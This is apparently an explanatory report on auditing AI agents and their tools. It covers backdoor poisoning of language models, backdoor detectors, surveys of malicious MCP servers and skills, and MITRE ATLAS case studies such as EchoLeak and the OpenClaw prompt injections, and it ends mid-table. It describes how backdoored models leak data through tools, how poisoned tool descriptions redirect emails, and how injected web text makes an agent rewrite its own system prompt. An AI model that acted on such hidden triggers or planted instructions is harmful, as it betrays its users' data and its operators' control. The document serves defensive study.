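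Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and for the two smallest sizes they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

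The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it did not work with 100 documents. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

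The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

These results make it hard to audit training data by sampling. Suppose the 260 billion tokens came from about 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. An auditor would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 250. The auditor would also have to recognise it, which would be easy with gibberish but much harder with a document that looked normal.

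The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant any behaviour in any model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models may respond differently. Writing gibberish is much simpler than searching for invoices and emailing them to an attacker. The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor straight after the first stage of training, so they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

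Two papers from autumn 2026 show further limits of checking data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) reported that training data could pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acted against its developers' intentions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

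An audit that finds nothing therefore shows only that the data contains no examples its filters or reviewers could recognise. An example's effect can depend on the rest of the training set, so auditors need to examine the whole set and then test the finished model. Records of where each dataset came from and who changed it can narrow the search, but the assistant's builder may not have them, because developers often publish a model's weights without its training data.

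### Behaviour

Even if the earlier checks reveal nothing, the auditor can test what the model does. A backdoor is hard to find this way because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger were three words from a list of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 32 years.

Prompt-injection fuzzers can improve an attack that partly works, but an auditor guessing at a backdoor's trigger may come very close to the right phrase and still see no sign of the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real triggers, the models usually behaved normally.

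*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports on models that researchers trained with backdoors to make agents leak data through their tools. In every configuration, the backdoor worked in more than 94% of queries containing the trigger. The altered models still looked normal on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, where they scored less than 1% below the originals.

The researchers also ran 5,000 ordinary queries for each configuration, and in most configurations the backdoor misfired on 0.3% of them or fewer. At 0.3%, a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary tasks would expect about three unexplained actions. A tester who read only the agent's answers would probably miss them. A complete log of tool calls might reveal them, but only if the tester investigated the three odd runs instead of dismissing them as random errors.

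Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for backdoors more directly. These methods differ in how much access the auditor needs and in what counts as a detection.

| Study | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) | Ability to send prompts | Trigger found in 2.16% of iterations | 2 in 1,185 iterations on clean models |
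| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | Weights of the suspect model and comparable clean models | Every backdoored model tested | 2 of 6 clean models before a correction, 0 of 6 after it |
| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) | Access to the model's internals and an input containing the trigger | Near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary inputs | Not a separate rate |

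*Output-to-Input Loops* requires the least access. The program feeds each of the model's outputs back as its next input, so that the conversation may drift towards the trigger. Repeating the same prompt found a trigger in only 0.83% of iterations. With the feedback loop, Qwen-3 produced ten triggers in 142 iterations, but neither method found a trigger in one of the six models tested.

The 2.16% is a rate per iteration, not the share of backdoored models the program caught. If every iteration had an independent 2.16% chance of finding a trigger, 100 iterations would find one about 89% of the time. The program failed completely on one model, so the chance isn't the same for every model, and more iterations might not have helped.

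False alarms add up in the same way. Two in 1,185 iterations is only 0.17%, but at that rate about 16% of clean models would set off at least one alarm in 100 iterations. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so the risk may be concentrated in particular models. An auditor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and check whether the suspected trigger works repeatedly.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that scores a model based on how fine-tuning changed its weights, and flags the model if its score is higher than any from a group of clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged all 50 backdoored models and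 none of the six clean ones in a new test.

Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The threshold for the Qwen model family rested on a single clean model. The method also needs clean models similar enough to the suspect for a fair comparison. The assistant's builder may not know how the stranger trained the office model, which would make similar clean models hard to produce.

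*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* tests whether a detector can recognise inputs that activate a backdoor. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well, the paper's new method and earlier ones based on the model's internal activity all scored above 0.94. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of the earlier methods fell to nearly chance, while the new method remained almost perfect. The new method also scored perfectly on a model whose backdoor the researchers had disguised to evade the earlier methods.

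A company can't tell from an AUROC score how many ordinary emails would set off an alarm at the threshold it chose. The detector also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it might catch the attack when the stranger sends the trigger to the assistant, but the builder can't use it beforehand to confirm that the model is clean.

All three studies planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which models were compromised and could measure detection. Real attackers might choose different triggers. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that many existing detectors assume narrow, explicit triggers and don't work well when the trigger or the hidden behaviour depends on meaning. It also criticises methods that need repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search, because they need more computation as the search grows. The paper proposes a competing method, but the near-chance scores on the complex trigger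 support its first criticism.

A clean result therefore means only that a particular detector found no backdoor of the kind it can recognise. MITRE's mitigation Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) recommends testing for backdoor triggers but sets no standard for how much testing is enough. The assistant's builder can reduce the remaining risk by limiting which addresses the send tool may write to, because that limit applies whether the instruction to send invoices comes from a hostile email or from the model's weights.

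## Audits of the tools that agents use

Builders often take an agent's tools from strangers too. Suppose the builder of the email assistant wants it to copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, and finds a free tool online. The tool will probably be an MCP server (a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol) or a skill like those tested on OpenClaw, which may consist only of written instructions. Public registries list tens of thousands of both and do little to vet them.

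### How a tool differs from a software library

An agent's model chooses when to call a tool, based partly on text written by the tool's author, whereas a programmer decides when a program calls a library. The descriptions of all the tools share one context, whichever tool the model uses.

A malicious tool description can do harm through a different, legitimate tool. For example, an invoice tool's description could lead the model to change the recipient whenever it uses a separate tool to send an email. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this kind of attack on four desktop applications. It worked in most settings on three of them, while the fourth, Claude Desktop, sometimes blocked the call.

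The builder may also have no way to read the tool's code. A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, but the user connects to a remote one through a web address, and the remote server's owner can change its code at any time. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), the owner can also change the tool's description after the user has approved it, and the application has no built-in way to detect the change. The protocol doesn't require a log of tool calls either, so an investigator may find no record of what the tool did.

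This makes tools well suited to rug pulls, in which an attacker changes a tool after it has passed review. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to do this. The attacker can replace the tool's description, redirect the tool to another server, add a backdoor to its code or compromise software it depends on. The attacker may also escape notice by making a series of small changes instead of one large one.

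### Tool attacks in ATLAS

ATLAS has five closely related entries for attacks through tools. The broadest, *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005), is a sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise and covers attackers who target a tool to reach the agents that depend on it. A compromised tool can be valuable to an attacker because it may give access to the agent's other tools and permissions.

An attacker who writes a hostile invoice tool and uploads it to a registry is using MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* technique (AML.T0104). The attack on the assistant begins when the assistant calls the tool, and MITRE classifies that step as *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002). An auditor who inspects the tool before installation may prevent that call.

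Inspecting a tool before installation can't prevent MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), in which the attacker alters a legitimate tool that the agent already uses. The attacker might change the tool's description, its parameters or where it sends its output, and gains lasting influence over the agent. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), the attacker plants a document, such as an invoice containing hidden instructions, where an unaltered tool will fetch it. No audit of the tool would reveal this attack, because the tool works as its author intended. Finding it requires the prompt-injection tests described earlier.

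These definitions come from D3FEND, so a team should check the numbers against the ATLAS release it cites.

### Surveys of MCP servers

Most large surveys of MCP servers look for flaws that developers introduce by mistake, like the unchecked paths from user input to executed code that AgentFuzz found in agents. These flaws do no harm until an attacker exploits them.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries. They ran their code scanner on listings from four of these and found flaws in 833 servers, about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 entries from which the scanner could extract tools. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed flaws in 37. Only 18 servers had suspicious descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations of attacks.

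Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry by searching their code for risky patterns. The scanner reported a high-severity problem in 11.1% of the scanned servers. Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. When Kraishan corrected for false positives separately for each type of problem, the high-severity share fell to about 7.6%. Most of that came from servers that accepted network connections without proper authentication. The correction made the largest difference to command injection, which fell from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%, because only seven of the 42 findings checked were real.

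The same scanner found no hostile instructions in tool descriptions. This puts the share of servers with obvious tool poisoning below about 0.03%, although the scanner could miss unusual or disguised wording. A 2025 survey of 1,899 servers by Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The two surveys used different samples and detectors, so the gap isn't evidence that poisoning became rarer. Li and Gao's 18 suspicious servers, mostly demonstrations, fit better with the lower figure.

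Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can save a forbidden command in a script with the first tool, then run the script with the second. An auditor who approved each tool separately could miss this flaw.

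Zha and colleagues searched 10,121 servers for such flaws and for flaws in single tools. Their program produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about combinations. In an isolated environment, they reproduced 124 of the 150 reports they tried, including 19 of the 20 about combinations. None of those 19 attacks worked when the researchers ran only the final step, which is good evidence that the earlier step mattered. The program looked for combinations only within a single server, so it would miss a dangerous combination of the invoice tool and the assistant's own send tool.

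In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 running servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Live tests can reveal setup problems that may not appear in a server's published code. But 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed disappeared within three days, so findings about particular servers can go out of date quickly.

### Careless and malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, examined 31,132 skills from two registries in December 2025 and found at least one flaw in 26.1%. They considered the flaws in 5.2% of skills severe enough to suggest malice, but said their scanner could not reliably separate malice from negligence. In a smaller sample whose flaws they sorted by type, the most common flaw was that a skill did not specify exact versions of the other software it used. An attacker could exploit this by releasing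 a malicious update to that software, but the skill's author may only have been careless.

A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked specifically for malicious skills among 98,380 from the same registries. Pattern searches and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and changes to files. Of the flagged skills, 762 showed warning signs when run. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full sample. The registries later removed all 157.

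The 0.16% is a lower bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the flagged skills that they had not confirmed, and 1.9% turned out to be attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, the full group of unconfirmed skills would contain about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the 413 had triggers that did not activate during the 60-second test, so the test didn't show everything those skills could do, though a dormant trigger doesn't prove malice. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed their first search.

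Even if the true share of malicious skills were several times higher, it would still be far below 26.1%. The 26.1% figure is a reason to repair or restrict many skills, but treating it as the share written by criminals would be a serious mistake.

A skill that looks suspicious on its own may be ordinary in context, such as one that reads login keys in a project for managing servers. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and found that the registries' scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of those they examined. The researchers then used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills with the projects they came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

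That figure is probably too low for skills in general. The comparison left out ClawHub, a registry where attackers have uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, because ClawHub doesn't link its skills to projects. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a hostile skill. Two reviewers checked 18 projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but with such a small sample, the true share of harmful projects could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

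| Survey | Sample | Flagged | Result of further checks | What the checks looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 MCP entries | 2.7% | 37 of 41 servers confirmed | Code flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | 11.1% | About 7.6% after correction | High-severity weaknesses |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers | 27,123 reports | 124 of 150 reports reproduced | Exploitable flaws |
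| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1% | 52 of 60 alerts correct in a labelled sample | Flaws, careless or malicious |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills | 4.4% | 0.16% confirmed | Malicious behaviour |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | All, by selection | 0.52% still suspicious | Suspicious projects |

Confirmed malicious skills can also come from only a few sources or be copies of one another. A single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of those that Liu, Chen and colleagues found. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 81% to two accounts. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in *Technical Report* (2026), but it counted copies separately and did not have time to review every skill it had flagged.

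### How many alerts are correct

As with model files, false alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, 1% of them malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of the malicious tools but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It finds 95 of the 100 malicious tools but also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about a third of its 293 alerts are correct.

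Reviewers in the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, one person would need 73 to 147 hours to review the 293 alerts. If only 0.16% of the tools were malicious, the scanner would find about 15 of 16 malicious tools and raise about 200 false alarms, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct.

The scanner in this example is better than available scanners. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they considered harmless. The table applies four of the rates they measured to the same invented registry.

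| Scanner | Malicious tools found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98 | 2,319 | 4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Sentry's scanner would suit a registry with enough reviewers to check thousands of alerts. VirusTotal would give reviewers few false alarms but miss 78 of the 100 malicious tools. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate may be low partly because Guo and colleagues took the harmless skills from ClawHub after its security screening, which uses VirusTotal.

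The share of malicious skills that a scanner catches also depends on the attacks in the test. Guo and colleagues generated most of their malicious skills to cover many methods, whereas the real ones mostly used one trick, requiring the user or agent to install fake software first. VirusTotal's detection rate varied by up to 66 percentage points across parts of the collection. On real skills alone, VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

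Results for a single product can differ just as much between studies. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In Guo and colleagues' test, the scanner's version without a language model caught 35.6% of malicious skills and flagged 9.6% of harmless ones. The studies used different samples and different rules for turning the scanner's warnings into a verdict. A buyer therefore needs to know which settings and attacks produced an advertised detection rate.

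Using several scanners can produce conflicting verdicts and still miss problems. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined. Two people then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. When the results were weighted to represent the 276 skills eligible for review, the best scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst had flagged 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These concerns included privacy and financial risks, so the 24% is not an estimate of hidden malware.

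### Reading a tool and running it

Reading the invoice tool's code may reveal a hidden connection to an outside server or a careless flaw that an attacker could exploit. But a code scanner may miss hostile instructions written in ordinary English. In the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the individual problems were in the main instruction file and 8.5% were in executable code. One attacker's reuse of templates probably influenced those shares, but they still give a strong reason to audit the text too. If the tool runs remotely, its description may be all the builder can read.

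Scanners that read only a tool's description miss many attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that inspected the tool list each server advertised. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious cases and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its alerts were no better than chance. The scanner missed reworded instructions and could not detect changes that affected only the code. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), another scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers, all of which had poisoned descriptions.

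Running the tool in isolation can reveal what it does, regardless of how its author described it. The builder could give the invoice tool fake invoices and passwords, then watch which files it opens and what data it sends out. The main weakness is that a hostile tool may act only on a particular date, for a particular user or in a later session. A longer test would catch some of these cases, but the auditor can't try every condition.

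Some attacks also leave little for a monitor to record. Guo and colleagues found that malicious code left clear traces in files, processes or network traffic, but injected instructions left none in the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). If a skill makes the assistant give biased summaries, for example, the computer may behave exactly as it does during honest work. Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge these cases, so the verdicts depend on that model's accuracy.

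The monitor also needs a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour. In the kernel-level study, a program that monitored system activity caught every attack but also flagged every harmless session, because its rules were designed for ordinary servers and the agent's normal behaviour triggered them. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes addressing this problem by running the same task with and without the skill. If a harmful effect appears only when the skill is present, the skill probably caused it. Disguising the code doesn't hide the effect, but the test still has to create the conditions that trigger it. An auditor should run both versions several times before attributing the effect to the skill.

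### Checking again after updates

An audit applies only to the version that the auditor saw. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had only rewritten their descriptions, but 370 had moved a remote service to a different host. Many of those moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

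Changes are less common across the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Kraishan's share is higher because it covers only servers with several versions and counts changes over their entire published history.

Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers whose descriptions had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description changes to rank them by, and the method can't rank new servers at all. Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the description whenever its hash changes, and sweeping the whole registry periodically.

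To protect the email assistant, the builder has to save the tool descriptions that come directly from the server and compare them each time the assistant connects. A registry hash would not be enough, because the registry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters and the registry doesn't store the longer descriptions that the model reads. For a local tool, the builder can also pin the code to the audited version, so that an update can't run until someone has reviewed it.

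Pinning a tool's version also helps if someone takes over the tool's address. Li and Gao found 516 server listings that attackers could hijack by registering account names that the original developers had deleted or changed. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills with a similar weakness. A stored hash would reveal the substituted code, and so would a signature check if the attacker lacked the original developer's key.

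The builder can check a remote tool's descriptions but not the code behind them. The tool's owner could start copying the invoices that pass through the server without changing any description. The builder can limit the damage by sending the tool only the figures it needs, or avoid the risk by choosing a tool that runs locally without network access.

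## Reports of attacks on deployed agents

In September 2025, an attacker used an email tool for AI agents to steal its users' messages. The tool was an MCP server for Postmark, a service that companies use to send marketing and automatic emails. Postmark had not registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages, so the attacker took it and published harmless versions of the tool. Once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every email sent through it to the attacker.

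Koi Research, a security firm, reported the theft, and MITRE added it to ATLAS as case study AML.CS0053. MITRE says the attacker obtained emails but doesn't say how many people were affected.

### How a report becomes a case study

MITRE breaks each report into steps, gives each step a tactic and a technique, and records which step led to which. The Postmark case has nine steps, including the six below.

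| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker posed as Postmark on npm | Defense Evasion | Impersonation (AML.T0073) |
| The attacker published the malicious version | Resource Development | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115.002) |
| Earlier, harmless versions had won users' trust | Defense Evasion | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) |
| Organisations upgraded | Initial Access | AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) |
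| Their agents used the tool | Execution | Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) |
| The tool copied emails to the attacker | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

MITRE's steps sometimes describe what an attacker planned rather than what happened. In July 2025, someone used an access key with overly broad permissions to add a destructive prompt to the Amazon Q coding extension. Amazon released the altered version to users four days later. MITRE's last step describes the agent deleting files and cloud resources, but MITRE's summary quotes Amazon as saying that a syntax error stopped the code from running. Amazon withdrew that version and released a clean one.

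MITRE also labels each case as an incident, which involved a real attacker, or an exercise, in which researchers demonstrated an attack. Companies may describe the same event differently. Trend Micro called its submission, AML.CS0028, a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE labels it an exercise because Trend Micro's researchers had found exposed stores of packaged software where an attacker could have altered AI models.

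Of the 39 case studies numbered AML.CS0023 to AML.CS0061, MITRE labels 27 as exercises and 12 as incidents. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the 12 incidents involved prompt injection, and neither injection is known to have worked. One was the Amazon Q attack. The other was a malware prototype containing text meant to fool AI malware detectors, but the text had no effect on the models Check Point Research tried.

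These numbers don't measure how often attacks happen or succeed. An attack enters ATLAS only if someone discovers and discloses it and MITRE accepts it. Trend Micro noted in 2025 that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has since introduced procedures that make it easier for outsiders to submit case studies. Researchers and security companies have reason to publicise the flaws they find, while thieves try to stay hidden and victims may prefer to keep quiet. The catalogue therefore probably overrepresents demonstrations.

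### The OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026, MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. The investigation covered four cases reported between 25 January and 3 February. MITRE called them incidents in the report, but its catalogue labels all four as exercises.

**Exposed control panels.** Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. Some had no login, and a configuration error let O'Reilly bypass the login on others. The agents' settings contained unencrypted keys for services such as Slack and Telegram. O'Reilly could also give the agents orders through their chat windows, and at least one ran commands with full administrator rights inside its container (an isolated environment meant to confine it).

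**A poisoned skill.** O'Reilly then published a skill with a hidden instruction on ClawdHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. According to MITRE's report, the skill's download count passed 4,000 within an hour. According to the case study, O'Reilly had inflated the count with a script, and 16 users ran the skill in its first eight hours. The skill only contacted O'Reilly's server and warned the user, but it could have stolen passwords. The agent asked for permission before running the skill's command, and users may have approved because the server's address resembled the registry's.

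Researchers at DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw user's computer. The linked page stole the key to OpenClaw's control panel, used it to switch off the agent's confirmation requests and isolation, and then ran commands. The attack didn't need the model to process any text or follow any instructions. According to Conscia, a security vendor, version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

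**Remote control through a web page.** HiddenLayer's researchers asked OpenClaw to summarise a page containing a hidden prompt injection. The agent ran a script from the page's owner, which added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. From then on, even a greeting from the user would make the agent fetch new instructions from the researchers' server and carry them out.

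MITRE combined the cases into a graph to look for steps they shared. Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The table shows where the main ones appear in MITRE's case records.

| Case | Prompt injection | Agent's tools misused | Settings changed | Keys stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
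| Poisoned skill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One-click takeover | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remote control through a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

MITRE classifies the prompt injection in the first case under the indirect sub-technique, which is questionable because O'Reilly typed straight into the agent's chat window, and that is direct injection. A team that counts techniques across case studies should therefore read the steps as well as the labels.

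Because the attacks share steps, a defence aimed at one of those steps might stop several of them. For example, blocking sensitive tools while the agent is reading text from outsiders could have interrupted both the poisoned-skill attack and the hostile web page attack. But four exercises, two of them by the same person, are weak evidence of which techniques criminals will prefer. MITRE proposes using a technique's maturity as a rough guide to its likelihood in the real world, though a technique needs only one successful demonstration to be graded "demonstrated".

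The more useful part of the investigation may be its list of design weaknesses. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, skills and its user in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each source or when to discard the text. The same agent that read strangers' text could also take powerful actions, such as deleting files or sending data out, without approval. MITRE recommends human approval for such actions, tighter tool permissions and separating the agent's components. It had no mitigation yet for three techniques used in the one-click takeover: malicious links, changes to an agent's settings, and escape from the container to the host computer.

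MITRE said it had found seven new techniques in the investigation. OpenClaw's community has also used ATLAS for its own draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent and its skill registry.

Real attackers also used the registry. Conscia describes a campaign that placed 341 malicious skills there, most of which delivered a program that steals passwords from Mac computers.

### EchoLeak: a demonstrated data theft

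EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending the worker one email. The worker didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the hostile email along with other material. It could then follow the email's instructions and put private information into the web address of an image. The worker's application would load the image automatically, which would send the information to the attacker.

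*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts, a filter that removed links, and a rule that restricted which websites the application could contact. The website rule failed because the request went through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use. MITRE labels it an exercise. It says that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that there is no evidence that real attackers used it. An attacker could have stolen any emails, files or project details that the worker could access.

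Researchers at Varonis later found other ways to steal data from Copilot through specially made links. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that SearchLeak combined prompt injection with ordinary web security flaws and could expose emails and login codes. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw, which Microsoft patched in August. The EchoLeak fix had closed one route, but Copilot could still read private data and act on text from strangers.

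### SesameOp: a real attack with no hijacked agent

Microsoft's incident response team discovered the SesameOp malware in July 2025 while investigating a spy who had been inside an organisation's network for months. SesameOp collected the attacker's commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, ran them on the victim's computer and returned the encrypted results the same way. To a network monitor, this traffic could look like a company program using an ordinary AI service.

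In the SesameOp attack, the attacker had already broken into the network before using OpenAI's service, which they chose because its traffic attracted little suspicion. They didn't trick a model or take over an AI agent, so a prompt-injection test would not have found SesameOp, but monitoring which programs contact AI services might have. Zenity contributed to the ATLAS case study of the attack.

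A provider can cut off this kind of channel by suspending the attacker's account or cancelling its key, but that would not remove the malware or show how the attacker got in. In February 2026, Check Point Research demonstrated a variation with no account to suspend, because it used the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot without logging in.

### Injections on the open web

Case studies describe individual attacks, while scans of the web can show how often people plant instructions for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches, more than half of which were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million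 addresses.

They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, bringing the total to 15,387. These additional injections came from targeted searches, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The table shows the apparent aims of the full set. Some injections had several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

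| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

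Website operators had written 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, often to deter programs that collect their content. Most of these injections were therefore not attempts to rob an agent's user. In the full set, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. About two-thirds of the affected pages that the researchers could check in an archive had contained an injection a year earlier.

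Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received only a page's plain text obeyed in 8% of runs. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the experiment didn't measure whether an agent would take a harmful action.

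The scan probably missed many injections. It searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and could not cover pages behind a login or pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. It also could not detect injections emailed to a company's assistant.

Google scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between two and three billion pages a month. The increase justifies further monitoring but can't establish a long-term trend.

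Google found few attempts to steal data, all of them crude, and no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Palo Alto Networks also described cases in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither it nor Google estimated how common injections were across the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite the 1.2-billion-address scan and Google's 32% figure as evidence that injections have spread across the web.

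### Which tested attacks have appeared in use

The table compares researchers' demonstrations with the 12 incidents in MITRE's records, the OpenClaw campaign and the web scans.

| Attack | Shown by researchers | Use by real attackers |
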